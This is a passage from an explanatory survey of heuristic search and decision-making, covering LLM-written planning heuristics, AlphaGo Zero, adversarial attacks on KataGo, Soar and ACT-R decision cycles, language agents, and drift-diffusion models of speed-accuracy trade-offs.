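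### Heuristics written by language models

Until recently, a planner used either a general heuristic such as FF or one that an expert had written for a particular kind of problem. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had language models write the specialized heuristics instead. They gave each model a description of a problem domain, two example tasks, parts of the planner's code and sample heuristics for other domains. The model then wrote 25 candidate heuristics in Python. The researchers tested each candidate on a set of training tasks and kept the one that helped the planner solve the most.

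They tested these heuristics with greedy best-first search on 720 new tasks from eight domains. Many of these tasks were much larger than the training tasks. The largest block problem had 488 blocks, for example, compared with 29 in training. The planner solved 120 tasks without any guidance, 243 with the FF heuristic, and 373 with the heuristics from the best model, DeepSeek R1. Although this planner was a slow one written for teaching, it solved more tasks with R1's heuristics than a much faster planner did with any of six standard heuristics, the best of which led to 324 solved tasks.

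Which heuristic solved more tasks depended on the domain. In Spanner, where a worker on a one-way path must collect enough spanners to tighten all the nuts at the end, R1's heuristic solved 70 of the 90 tasks and FF's solved 30. In Floortile, where robots paint floor tiles and cannot step on painted ones, R1's heuristic solved 4 tasks and FF's solved 10.

The language models' code was often crude. R1's rule for blocks counts the same block several times if several misplaced blocks lie beneath it, so it can greatly overestimate the distance. About 8.5% of R1's candidates crashed on every training task. These flaws could not produce an invalid plan, because the search program applied the actions and checked the goal itself. Language models can also write whole plans without a search program, but something else must then check them.

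Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) improved on these results in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*. They looked for heuristics good enough to make search almost unnecessary. The planner should be able to reach the goal by repeatedly moving to any next state with a lower estimate, without getting stuck along the way. Whenever a candidate heuristic failed on a training task, the researchers showed the language model the state where the planner got stuck and asked for a corrected version.

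In one of their examples, the top blocks of two stacks of two have to change places. The model's first heuristic counted two actions for each misplaced block, which gave an estimate of 4. When the planner picked up either block, the heuristic also counted the other as being in the way, and the estimate rose to 5. Every available move therefore seemed to make things worse. The corrected heuristic accounted from the start for the blocks being in each other's way. Its estimate was 6, the true distance, and picking up a block lowered it to 5.

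These heuristics solved an average of 623 out of 900 tasks. The 2025 method solved 573 with the same newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and FF solved 298. In Floortile, even the 2025 method solved 30 tasks with the newer model, while FF solved 11, so the earlier weakness was not a permanent limit on what language models can write. In 2,700 test runs, the planner got stuck only once at a state with no better neighbour. In all the other failures, it ran out of time.

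Gestrin and Seipp used language models to evolve general heuristics, which brought a much smaller gain. The best one solved 368 of 720 tasks, compared with 352 for the best of 19 existing heuristics. It is a variant of FF with extra penalties, including one for relaxed plans that change the same thing more than once. Part of the gain came from a better balance between accuracy and speed, since a more accurate heuristic usually takes longer to compute.

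A* is guaranteed to find a shortest plan if its heuristic is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates the distance to the goal. None of the heuristics described so far in this line of work comes with a proof of admissibility. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, October 2026) solved this problem by having GPT-5.6 Sol write each heuristic together with such a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

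The proof shows that the estimate is zero at every goal and that no action lowers it by more than the action's cost. Over any plan, the estimate therefore falls to zero by at most the plan's total cost, so it cannot have started higher than that cost.

One of the heuristics estimates how many actions a lift needs to deliver its passengers. It counts two actions for each waiting passenger, who has to get in and out, and one for each passenger already in the lift. It then adds one for each floor, other than the current one, where the lift still has to stop. Suppose the lift is on the ground floor and two people are waiting on different floors above to go down to the ground floor. The estimate is 4 + 2 = 6, but the lift needs 7 actions because the heuristic doesn't count the trip back to the floor where it started.

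LeanPlan found shortest plans for 281 of the 900 tasks, while Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, found them for 221. Much of the gain came from the Spanner domain, where LeanPlan solved 72 tasks to Scorpion's 30. Scorpion did better in four of the ten domains. Writing and proving a heuristic cost about $17 per domain on average.

The guarantee applies only if a task meets the assumptions of the proof. LeanPlan checks this before it starts, and it rejected 3 of the 1,170 tasks in the full test because they didn't meet the assumptions. The guarantee also depends on some code that nobody has proved correct, including the part that reads the problem description.

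Finding an optimal plan remains much harder than finding any valid plan. On the same 900 tasks, with the same five-minute limit per task, Pereira and colleagues' method from May solved more than twice as many as LeanPlan. It solved all 90 of the lift tasks, while LeanPlan solved 37 and unguided search solved 30. The comparison is rough because the two methods used different planners and models, but it fits Helmert and Röger's finding that good estimates do little to shorten the proof that no better plan exists.

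### When the search stops before the goal

A search that reaches the goal confirms that the plan works, but many programs have to act before then. They rely on estimates of how far the last states they examined are from the goal, and these estimates can be wrong. Hansson and Mayer (1989), in *Heuristic Search as Evidential Reasoning*, argue that searching deeper does not necessarily solve this problem. A deeper search examines many more states, so it is more likely to find one whose estimate is misleadingly good.

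Hansson and Mayer tested this on the eight puzzle, a three-by-three version of the fifteen puzzle. Their program looked a fixed number of moves ahead, took one step towards the state with the lowest Manhattan distance, and then searched again. It seemed to choose better moves when it looked further ahead, but much of the improvement came from 17 of the puzzle's 181,440 states, those with a Manhattan distance of 3 or less. Fifteen of them were within three moves of the goal, so such a low estimate was nearly always reliable. When Hansson and Mayer replaced the estimates for these states with a slightly higher number, the improvement soon stopped, and with deep enough search the program chose little better than at random.

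Hansson and Mayer instead treated each estimate as evidence of the true distance. Their program used records of how often each Manhattan distance had occurred with each true distance. It also used one estimate to correct another, since neighbouring states can differ by at most one move in their distance from the goal. It chose a move towards the goal more than 70% of the time after examining about 175 states. The program that treated the estimates as exact had to examine about six million states to do as well.

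### Learned estimates in Go

Go programs have this problem on a much larger scale. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and a game lasts for hundreds of moves, so a search from the middle of the game rarely reaches the end. For decades, nobody could write a good formula for judging unfinished positions.

AlphaGo, from the company DeepMind, learned to judge them with neural networks. A *policy network* gives each legal move a probability of being worth playing, and a *value network* estimates who will win. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, combined the two in one network. It uses the network to build a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time:

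1. Starting from the current position, it follows the most promising move at each step until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. The network gives a value for this position and probabilities for the moves available there.
3. The program adds the value to the running average of every move on the path that led there.

After many rounds, it plays the move it has tried most often.

To decide which move is most promising in step 1, the program adds two numbers. The first is the average value found so far after that move. The second is a bonus proportional to

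*P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*),

where *P* is the network's probability for the move, *N* is the number of times the program has tried any move from that position, and *n* is the number of times it has tried this one. Suppose it has made 100 tries. One move has a probability of 0.6, an average value of 0.10 and 80 tries. Another has a probability of 0.1, an average value of 0.05 and 4 tries. If the bonus is equal to the formula, the first move scores 0.10 + 0.07 = 0.17, and the second scores 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. The program tries the second move next. The network's first impressions therefore guide the search early on, and the results count for more as they build up.

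AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves. After each game, it adjusted its neural network to predict the moves its search had selected and the winner. The network gradually learned to recognise good moves that had previously taken a search to find, which made later searches stronger. DeepMind (2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

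Search still greatly improved the finished program. AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, when it played whichever move the network rated highest. The lower rating was slightly below that of the first AlphaGo, which beat the European champion in 2015. Elo predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, and by that measure the network alone would win only about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

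### Positions that KataGo misjudges

Search can correct many of the network's mistakes, but it evaluates the results with the same network. If the network misjudges a whole class of positions in the same way, the averages will be wrong too. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found such a class in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. They trained a second program only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, and gave it access to KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

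The resulting program, or *adversary*, plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by letting it form a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounding the ring from the outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until the ring can no longer be saved. The adversary won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move, far more than KataGo needs to play at a superhuman level. It could still win when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned to beat KataGo in the same way without a computer.

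In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of removing the weakness. The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, was to start a small fraction of its training games from positions containing such rings. The second was to train KataGo and the adversary against each other for nine rounds. The third was to train a new Go program that used a transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of network.

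The first two defences worked well against the attacks they had trained on, but new adversaries beat all three:

| Program under attack | Attack | Positions searched per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
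| KataGo, May 2024, with further training | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | Separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

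In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevents it from taking a stone back. The other attacks all use rings whose differences in size and shape a person would barely notice. KataGo seems to have learned to defend against particular rings without learning the general idea that a ring can be captured.

More search helped against some of these attacks. The adversary that won 81% of its games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move won only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096. But other attacks still worked at 65,536. The defences also increased the computing power needed for attacks, although training the 81% adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat. Tseng and colleagues think that enough varied attacks might eventually produce a robust program. They suspect that the weakness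 comes from self-play, since a program that only plays against itself may never meet an opponent that exploits its mistakes.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat the program KataGo by two games to one, with a two-stone handicap in Shin's favor. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) values this handicap at about 17 points, and *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin won the last game by 11.5 points. Shin also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin's plan in the second game was to keep the board simple and protect the lead from the handicap, which is a different approach from the ring attack. The win does not show that KataGo has lost its advantage in an even game.

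According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the Chinese champion Ke Jie said during a livestream in August that people can now beat the strongest Go programs by pretending to play badly. They make messy, seemingly senseless moves, and the program follows along until its position collapses. He said this can work even if the program gets nine handicap stones, an enormous advantage. This sounds much like the earlier attacks and suggests that the weakness remains, but Ke did not give a win rate or say which versions had lost.

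## How Soar and ACT-R choose what to do

A *cognitive architecture* is a design for a program that decides what to do next in any task, using the same memories and processes each time. KataGo, by contrast, only chooses moves in Go, and a planner only finds actions that lead to a stated goal. Langley (2017), in *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures*, compares a cognitive architecture to the architecture of a building, where the floors, rooms and doors stay fixed while the furniture and people change. In a cognitive architecture, the knowledge changes, and much of it takes the form of production rules like those in SAGE.

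Soar and ACT-R are the two oldest and most widely used examples. Newell, Paul Rosenbloom and John Laird built Soar, which dates from 1982 and descends directly from the Logic Theorist and GPS. The psychologist John Anderson and colleagues developed ACT-R. Laird (2021) explains in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* that ACT-R is mainly for modelling human behaviour and Soar is mainly for building capable agents, although researchers have used each for both.

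Soar and ACT-R both repeat a short cycle in which they select one step and carry it out. In models of human thinking, each cycle represents about 50 milliseconds. The current situation often allows several steps, and the two programs choose among them differently.

### One decision in Soar

In many rule-based programs, each rule is a possible action, and the program picks one rule to apply. Soar instead chooses among operators and divides the knowledge about each operator between several rules. Some rules propose it, others evaluate it, and others carry it out. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes the cycle as follows:

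1. Soar adds new information from its sensors and long-term memories to working memory.
2. Every proposal rule that matches the situation proposes an operator. Evaluation rules add *preferences*, such as "this operator is better than that one", "this one is the best possible" or "reject this one". Matching rules act in parallel, and the step ends when no more rules apply.
3. A fixed procedure uses the preferences to select one operator.
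4. Application rules carry out the operator.
5. Soar sends any resulting commands to the motors or to its other modules.

In the three-block problem described earlier, C starts on A, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Proposal rules propose the three legal moves: C to the table, C onto B, and B onto C. Suppose Soar also has an evaluation rule that enforces building from the bottom up. It rejects the second and third moves, so Soar selects the first.

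Soar keeps a proposal only as long as its conditions hold. For example, if a rule proposes that a robot move forward when nothing is in its way, Soar withdraws the proposal as soon as an obstacle comes within range.

### Impasses and substates

Without the evaluation rule, Soar would have three proposed moves and no basis for choosing among them. It would reach an *impasse* and open a *substate*, a separate workspace for choosing a move. The same decision cycle runs there, but Soar can try out moves in a model of the blocks without touching the real ones.

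Soar could search ahead in the substate and find that the goal is two moves away after C goes to the table, three after C goes onto B, and four after B goes onto C. It then adds a preference for moving C to the table. This resolves the impasse, so Soar deletes the substate and selects the move.

An impasse also occurs when no rule proposes an operator, or when Soar has selected an operator but lacks the rules to carry it out. For example, a robot might select "fetch the cup" and use a substate to divide the job into finding the cup, going to it, picking it up and returning. If it gets stuck on one of these steps, it opens another substate. Soar can create a subgoal from any gap in the knowledge needed for a decision, whereas means-ends analysis creates one from an operator's unmet condition.

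The method Soar uses in a substate depends on its rules. *SOAR* (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1987) lists hill climbing, means-ends analysis and A* among the methods Soar had already used. These methods take time, so a programmer can add rules that make Soar accept a poor or even random choice when time runs short. A change in the outside world can also end an impasse. If someone removes all but one of the blocks Soar is choosing between, only one proposal remains and Soar selects it.

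### Storing the result as a rule

When a substate produces a result, Soar can store it as a new rule, called a *chunk*. Soar traces the result back through the rules that produced it to find which facts from the original situation those rules used. These facts become the chunk's conditions, and the result becomes its action. The next time Soar encounters the same arrangement of blocks, the chunk supplies the preference in step 2, so no impasse occurs.

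A chunk can also apply to new cases, because Soar replaces specific details with variables where it can. *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, part of the Soar manual, gives the example of an agent that does subtraction. The agent learned 1,263 rules with an older version of chunking, which kept the exact digits in each rule, and 8 with the newer version.

Chunks take time to use, as the stored plans did in DAEDALUS. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* reports that a learned rule can take longer to use than the problem solving it replaced, and proposes changes to the learning process that prevent this. For the current version of Soar, Laird reports that learning a chunk adds little overhead and that the improvement in performance is much greater than this overhead.

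### How a chunk repeats a mistake

In the substate, Soar compares the possible moves before choosing one. Once it has a chunk for that choice, it makes the same choice without comparing the moves again. If the original conclusion was wrong, Soar repeats the error faster and skips the reasoning that might have exposed it.

The Soar manual calls a chunk correct if it gives the same result as the original reasoning would have. A correct chunk can therefore still be wrong about the world. Suppose a robot's map wrongly shows that a corridor is open. The robot plans a route in a substate, concludes that the corridor is the quickest way, and stores a rule for preferring it. The rule accurately summarises the planning, but the robot will keep heading for a blocked corridor.

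The chunk can continue to recommend the corridor after the map is corrected. This can happen if Soar retrieved the map directly into the substate, because it then treats the map as part of the temporary reasoning and leaves it out of the chunk's conditions.

Sound reasoning can also produce a bad chunk if Soar leaves out a relevant condition. Suppose the robot uses a substate to list the hazards on a route, finds none, and concludes that the route is safe. Soar has no general way to express "the list was empty" as a condition on the original situation, so it omits this condition. The resulting chunk is *over-general* because it also applies when the route has a hazard. Soar allows such chunks by default. According to the manual, the omission is harmless in some programs, and a setting that blocks these chunks would prevent some agents from learning any rules.

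Laird says the current method ensures that chunks are correct relative to the reasoning in the substate. This seems too strong, because according to the manual, there are several known causes of incorrect chunks and Soar does not yet have filters for all of them.

As early as 1987, Newell and colleagues listed recovery from over-generalised learning among the major abilities that Soar still lacked. Laird (1988), in *Recovery from Incorrect Knowledge in Soar*, proposed correcting the decisions that result from a bad rule instead of the rule itself. The bad rule can stay in memory as long as other knowledge overrides it when Soar makes a choice. However, Soar first needs evidence that the choice was wrong, such as a failed action or advice from a person.

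### Learning from rewards in Soar

Soar was originally an entirely symbolic system, but it can now also use numbers to choose between operators. A *numeric preference* estimates the future reward from choosing an operator in a given situation. Soar adjusts the estimate by reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards. In one common version, the update is

new estimate = old estimate + *a* × (reward + *g* × next estimate − old estimate).

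Here *a* sets how fast Soar learns, *g* sets how much future rewards count, and "next estimate" is the value of the next operator Soar selects. Suppose a move has an estimate of 4 and brings no immediate reward, but the next move has an estimate of 10. With *a* = 0.1 and *g* = 0.9, the new estimate is 4 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4) = 4.5. Over many attempts, a reward for picking up an object raises the estimates for the moves that led to it.

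Soar uses these numbers only when its other preferences don't settle the choice. A programmer can write a fixed rule that rejects any move leading to a collision, so the robot learns only which of the remaining moves works best. Laird points out that this makes learning faster and reduces the risk of dangerous behaviour.

Soar does not form chunks from substates that depended on numeric preferences. Choices based on these preferences can vary from one occasion to the next, so the same reasoning might lead to a different result, and a fixed rule could not summarise it correctly.

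### One cycle in ACT-R

Soar's working memory can hold any number of facts, while ACT-R's consists of a small set of *buffers*. Each buffer holds one record, such as the current goal, a fact retrieved from memory or an object in view. These records are called chunks in ACT-R, but in Soar a chunk is a learned rule.

In each cycle, ACT-R does the following:

1. It finds all the production rules whose conditions match the contents of the buffers.
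2. It takes the *utility* of each matching rule, a number that reflects how useful the rule has been, and adds some random noise.
3. It selects the rule with the highest total.
4. It applies that rule, which may change a buffer, request a fact from memory or start a movement.

The noise means that a rule with a lower utility sometimes wins. In the version of ACT-R described by Belavkin and Ritter (2003), the utility before noise is

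*U* = *PG* − *C*,

where *P* is the probability that using the rule will lead to the goal, *G* is the value of the goal, and *C* is the expected cost. ACT-R measures both *G* and *C* in units of time. Suppose *G* is 20 seconds. A careful method that works 90% of the time and takes 8 seconds has a utility of 0.9 × 20 − 8 = 10. A quick method that works half the time and takes 2 seconds has a utility of 0.5 × 20 − 2 = 8. If the goal were worth only 10 seconds, the utilities would be 1 and 3, and the quick method would be the better choice.

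With utilities of 10 and 8, the probability that ACT-R selects rule *i* is

*P*(*i*) = exp(*U*ᵢ / (√2 × *s*)) / Σⱼ exp(*U*ⱼ / (√2 × *s*)),

where *s* sets the amount of noise and the sum covers all the matching rules. For two rules, only the difference between their utilities matters. The probability of choosing the worse one is

1 / (1 + exp(2 / (√2 × *s*))).

When *s* is 1, this is 1 / (1 + 4.11), or about 20%. When *s* is 0.5, it is 1 / (1 + 16.9), or about 6%. Some descriptions of ACT-R leave out the √2, which gives about 12% and 2% instead, so published noise settings are comparable only if they use the same formula.

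### Why some noise is useful

More recent versions of ACT-R learn utilities directly from rewards. After a rule's *n*th use, its new utility is

*U*(*n*) = *U*(*n* − 1) + *a*[*R*(*n*) − *U*(*n* − 1)],

where *R*(*n*) is the reward the rule received and *a* is the learning rate. Each reward moves the utility part of the way towards itself. When a reward arrives, ACT-R updates every rule that has fired since the previous one, so a rule that contributed nothing can share the credit with the rules that did the work.

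ACT-R can only learn about rules that it uses. Suppose the quick method has a utility of 8 but would earn a reward of 14 each time. The careful method has a utility of 10 and earns 10 each time. Without noise, ACT-R would choose the careful method every time and never correct its underestimate of the quick method.

ACT-R takes about five choices on average to first try the quick method when *s* = 1, and about 18 when *s* = 0.5. If the learning rate is 0.2, the first reward raises the quick method's utility to 8 + 0.2 × (14 − 8) = 9.2, and with *s* = 1 ACT-R then selects it about 36% of the time. A second reward raises the utility to 10.16, above that of the careful method.

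However, if the original utilities of 10 and 8 were right, noise that made the model choose the worse rule 20% of the time would lower the average utility of its choices by about 0.4. *Simple utility learning*, a guide to a Python version of ACT-R, describes noise as controlling how much the model explores. Exploration helps a new learner more than an experienced one, unless the task changes and the old utilities go out of date.

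### Errors from memory

Even when ACT-R selects the right rule, the rule may retrieve the wrong record from memory. ACT-R gives each record an *activation*, a score that depends on how often and how recently it has used the record, how closely the record relates to the contents of the buffers, and how well it matches the request. ACT-R adds noise to this score too, and normally retrieves the record with the highest activation.

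The part of activation that comes from past use is the logarithm of a sum. Each use of a record adds *t*⁻ᵈ to the sum, where *t* is the number of seconds since that use and *d* is the rate of forgetting, often 0.5. One recent use can therefore add more than several older ones. With *d* at 0.5, a single use 4 seconds ago adds 0.5, while four uses about 100 seconds ago add about 0.1 each, or 0.4 in all.

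ACT-R can also retrieve a record that does not fully match the request, which is called *partial matching*. It lowers each record's activation according to how far the record differs from the request, but a mismatched record can still be retrieved if its activation started high enough. Suppose the request is for the sum of 3 and 4. The correct fact, 3 + 4 = 7, has an activation of 1.0. The fact 3 + 5 = 8 has an activation of 1.5 because of recent practice, and the mismatch penalty of 0.4 lowers it to 1.1. This is still higher than 1.0, so ACT-R would answer 8 even without noise.

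*A Functional Model of Sensemaking in a Neurocognitive Architecture* (Lebiere, Pirolli and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier arithmetic model by Lebiere whose wrong answers clustered around the right one, as they do for children in elementary school. The model was also more accurate on sums of two equal numbers, such as 4 + 4, and tended to give answers that were too low.

That model also used *blending*, in which ACT-R combines many similar records into one answer, giving more weight to those with higher activation. Blending can produce a sensible estimate for a case ACT-R has no record of, but it tends to pull unusually high or low values towards the average. Averaging over many attempts would not remove this error, because its direction is predictable.

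### A model of intelligence analysis

Lebiere and colleagues tested whether these mechanisms could explain biases in a more complicated setting. They built an ACT-R model of people analysing simulated intelligence reports and compared it with 45 employees of the research organisation MITRE. The same model performed all six tasks without changing its settings and carried its experience from each task to the next.

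In the first three tasks, participants saw events on a map, each labelled with the group that caused it. They then estimated the probability that each group was responsible for a new, unlabelled event. The first task had two groups, and the others had four. In the third, all the events were on roads, and participants had to judge distances along the roads.

The last three tasks gave participants clues and rules for interpreting them. For example, if an event fell inside a group's territory, that group became twice as likely to be responsible. If intercepted signals showed chatter from a group, that group became seven times as likely as each of the others. Participants updated their estimates after each clue, and in the sixth task they also chose which three of four types of clue to see. At the end of each trial in all six tasks, they allocated resources to the groups and scored points for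 what they had given to the group responsible.

Lebiere and colleagues modelled four biases:

- *Anchoring* means changing an estimate too little in response to new evidence. Suppose four groups each have a probability of 25%, and a clue makes one of them twice as likely. The right answer is 40% for that group and 20% for each of the others. The model might retrieve the correct 40% but leave the others at 25%. The computer display then scales the total of 115% down to 100%, which reduces the 40% to 35%.
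- *Confirmation bias* means giving too much weight to evidence for a favoured explanation. It can occur when a clue supports two groups but the analyst raises the probability only for the one already in the lead. Blending can also raise low probabilities too far.
- *Base-rate neglect* means ignoring how common something is. The model summarised each group's events by a central point, which did not include the number of events. If a new event was equally far from two groups with the same spread, the model would rate them as equally likely even if one had caused 60 events and the other 20. The right probabilities would be 75% and 25%. (The paper's abstract lists this bias as representativeness.)
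- *Probability matching* means dividing resources in proportion to the probabilities instead of putting everything on the most likely group. If the probabilities are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, matching scores 30 points on average and backing the leader scores 40. The model learned to hedge partly because the early tasks forced it to choose one group, and a wrong choice scored zero.

Lebiere and colleagues measured the first two biases by comparing the certainty of people's estimates with that of an ideal calculation. They counted too little certainty as anchoring and too much as confirmation bias. Their scale ran from 0, when every group has the same probability, to 1, when one group has all of it. In the first task, the ideal calculation scored 0.511, people scored 0.113, and the model scored 0.076, so both people and the model were much too cautious. The test is rough because it does not show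 which group an estimate favoured or why.

Across all the tasks, the model's estimates had an average fit of more than 0.7 with people's, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than giving every group the same probability. The model also accounted for about 65% of the variation in the certainty scores. In the fifth task, it correctly predicted whether people would be too cautious or too certain in 39 of 40 cases. But people were too cautious in at least 30 of these, so always predicting excess caution would also have worked fairly well.

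The model fitted people's judgments less well when a clue showed that an event was inside a group's territory. People tended to become too certain, while the model remained too cautious. Lebiere and colleagues suggest that people trusted the clue too much because they could see it so clearly on the map.

In a stronger test, the researchers compared the unchanged model with results from 103 students at Penn State University that were not available when they built it. The model accounted for about 59% of the variation in the students' certainty scores. Its overall fit improved, but it was worse at predicting how their probability estimates varied from trial to trial, perhaps because the students used different strategies.

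These results support the idea that ordinary memory processes can produce several biases at once, but they do not show that the architecture alone produces them. Lebiere and colleagues chose to have the model judge groups by their central points, which led directly to base-rate neglect. They also gave it examples of both probability matching and always choosing the most likely option, from which it could learn a strategy between the two. They attribute the biases to a combination of the architecture, the chosen strategies and the design of the task.

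### Deliberating or taking a chance

When nothing favours one option over the others, Soar stops to reason about them, while ACT-R adds random noise to their utilities and picks the highest. Soar takes longer but may find a good reason for its choice. ACT-R can act at once, but the noise will sometimes make it choose a worse option even when its utilities are accurate.

The difference is smaller when Soar has numeric preferences for all the remaining options, because it can then choose among them without an impasse, and that choice may also be partly random. ACT-R can deliberate too, but the programmer has to supply the rules. Laird notes that ACT-R has no automatic equivalent of substates, which makes it harder to build planning and reasoning about its own decisions. But Soar's unlimited working memory makes it less likely to reproduce the mistakes people make when they have too much to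 keep in mind.

Soar reaches an impasse, and deliberates further, only when its preferences are missing or in conflict. If a single false preference from a bad rule settles the choice, Soar immediately selects the wrong operator.

ACT-R is slower than Soar to rely on what it has learned. When two rules fire one after the other, ACT-R can combine them into a new rule, which starts with a low utility. It has to form the same rule many times before it regularly chooses the new rule over the original pair. Soar uses a new chunk as soon as it applies. Laird reports that researchers who wanted Soar to match human learning closely had to make it learn a rule several times before using it. The delay gives harmful rules less influence at first, but useful rules also take longer to help.

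### What language agents have taken over

A *language agent* is a program in which a language model chooses actions, uses tools and responds to the results over many steps. Like Soar and ACT-R, a language agent has to decide what to remember, what to do after a failure, and when it has enough information to act.

Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compared ten older architectures with eight general frameworks for running agents and 42 specialised systems, covering work up to 26 July 2026. They rated how fully the newer systems implemented each older mechanism, from merely having a similar idea to having a working mechanism that changes with experience. They found that many systems had reached the highest level for particular mechanisms, often by arriving at similar solutions independently of the older designs.

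AgeMem and Memory-R1 learn from results which memory operations to use, much as experience changes what ACT-R can easily retrieve. But none of the systems in the review combines memory retrieval and action choice the way ACT-R does. In ACT-R, activation affects which record the program retrieves and how long retrieval takes, while utility determines which action it chooses. A searchable store of old conversations is even less like ACT-R's memory, because its records don't necessarily become easier or harder to retrieve with use.

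For Soar, the closest equivalents are systems that deal with failure. PALADIN identifies the type of error a tool has produced and looks up a way to recover. Shepherd can return to an earlier point in a task and try a different course. Reflexion uses past failures to change what an agent does later. Each resembles part of what Soar does, but Fan and Lan found no system that combines all the steps: identifying what kind of decision failed, working on it in a protected workspace, returning the type of result that was missing, and storing a rule that contains only the conditions that mattered.

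Some agents also respond to uncertainty by doing more than picking an action. KnowNo asks a person for help when it is too uncertain, and UALA uses uncertainty to decide when to use a tool. Other programs switch between a fast and a slow solver. GraSP, which manages an agent's learned skills, combines several of these ideas:

1. It uses past success to judge how confident it should be in the skills it has retrieved, and hands low-confidence tasks to a method that alternates between reasoning and acting.
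2. Otherwise, it arranges the skills into a plan and checks the result of each step.
3. If a step fails, it tries a limited number of repairs.
4. If these also fail, it makes a new plan or returns to the step-by-step method.

Fan and Lan originally identified six gaps between the older architectures and current agents, but dropped one because of GraSP. The other five are all missing combinations of mechanisms, including mechanisms from ACT-R and Soar. One person made the ratings, which are provisional, and the review makes no claim about performance. Fan and Lan propose testing each combination against the best existing system, since an older design may not make a language agent more reliable.

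## Trading time against error

A solver that thinks longer usually makes fewer mistakes but acts later. Psychologists call this the *speed-accuracy trade-off*. Weighted A* makes a similar trade when it accepts a longer route in return for less searching. Most of the mathematics comes from much simpler problems, in which a person uses unclear evidence to choose between two options, such as deciding whether a cloud of flickering dots is drifting left or right.

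### Evidence and thresholds

The standard account of such choices is the *drift-diffusion model*, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in the 1970s. A running total of evidence starts at zero. Evidence for "right" pushes it up and evidence for "left" pushes it down. The person answers "right" if the total reaches a threshold of +*a*, and "left" if it reaches −*a*. Over a short time *dt*, the total changes by

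*dx* = *v* *dt* + *s* *dW*,

where *v* is the *drift*, or average strength of the evidence, *s* is the amount of noise, and *dW* is a random number with a mean of zero and a variance of *dt*. The noise sometimes carries the total to the wrong threshold.

Srivastava and Leonard (2014), in *Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks*, give formulas for how often this happens and how long a decision takes:

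error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2*va*/*s*²))

mean time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*va*/*s*²)

If both answers are equally likely at the start, the odds that the answer is right when the total reaches a threshold are exp(2*va*/*s*²) to 1, which gives the error rate. The mean time follows from the error rate. The total rises by *v* per unit of time on average, so *v* times the mean time equals the average final total. That total is +*a* after a right answer and −*a* after a wrong one, so its average is *a* × (1 − 2 × error rate), which equals *a* × tanh(*va*/*s*²).

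The table gives the results when *v* and *s* are both 1. Its last two columns show how many right answers a person would give in 100 units of time with a pause of 1 or 20 units between each decision and the next problem.

| Threshold | Errors | Mean time | Right answers, pause of 1 | Right answers, pause of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9% | 0.76 | 50.0 | 4.24 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.93 | 33.5 | 4.48 |
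| 3 | 0.25% | 2.99 | 25.0 | 4.34 |

Each step up in the threshold multiplies the odds of being right by about 7.4, so the error rate keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Each step adds about the same amount of time, but raising the threshold from 1 to 2 prevents ten errors in every hundred decisions, while raising it from 2 to 3 prevents fewer than two.

When evidence is half as strong, reaching the same accuracy takes four times as long on average. If *v* falls to 0.5, the threshold has to be 2 to keep the error rate at 11.9%, and the mean time rises from 0.76 to 3.05.

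For a fixed strength of evidence, this procedure is the most accurate at a given speed and the fastest at a given accuracy, according to Bogacz, Brown and colleagues in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*. They also prove that there is always a threshold that gives the most right answers per unit of time. Of the three thresholds in the table, the best is 1 when the pause is short and 2 when it is long, because a little extra thought adds proportionally less to the total time when the pause is long.

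The best amount of waiting also depends on the difficulty of the problem. As *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* explains, a person with very clear evidence needs to wait only briefly, and a person with no evidence should guess immediately. Waiting helps most on problems of middling difficulty.

Researchers mostly apply the model to very fast choices, and even there its simplest form does not fully fit the data. It predicts that wrong answers take as long as right ones, but people's errors are often slower. *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference Between Human and Rat* finds the basic model incompatible with data from either humans or rats. One fix is to let the drift vary from trial to trial, so that errors come mostly from trials with weak evidence, which are also the slow ones.

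### When the evidence misleads

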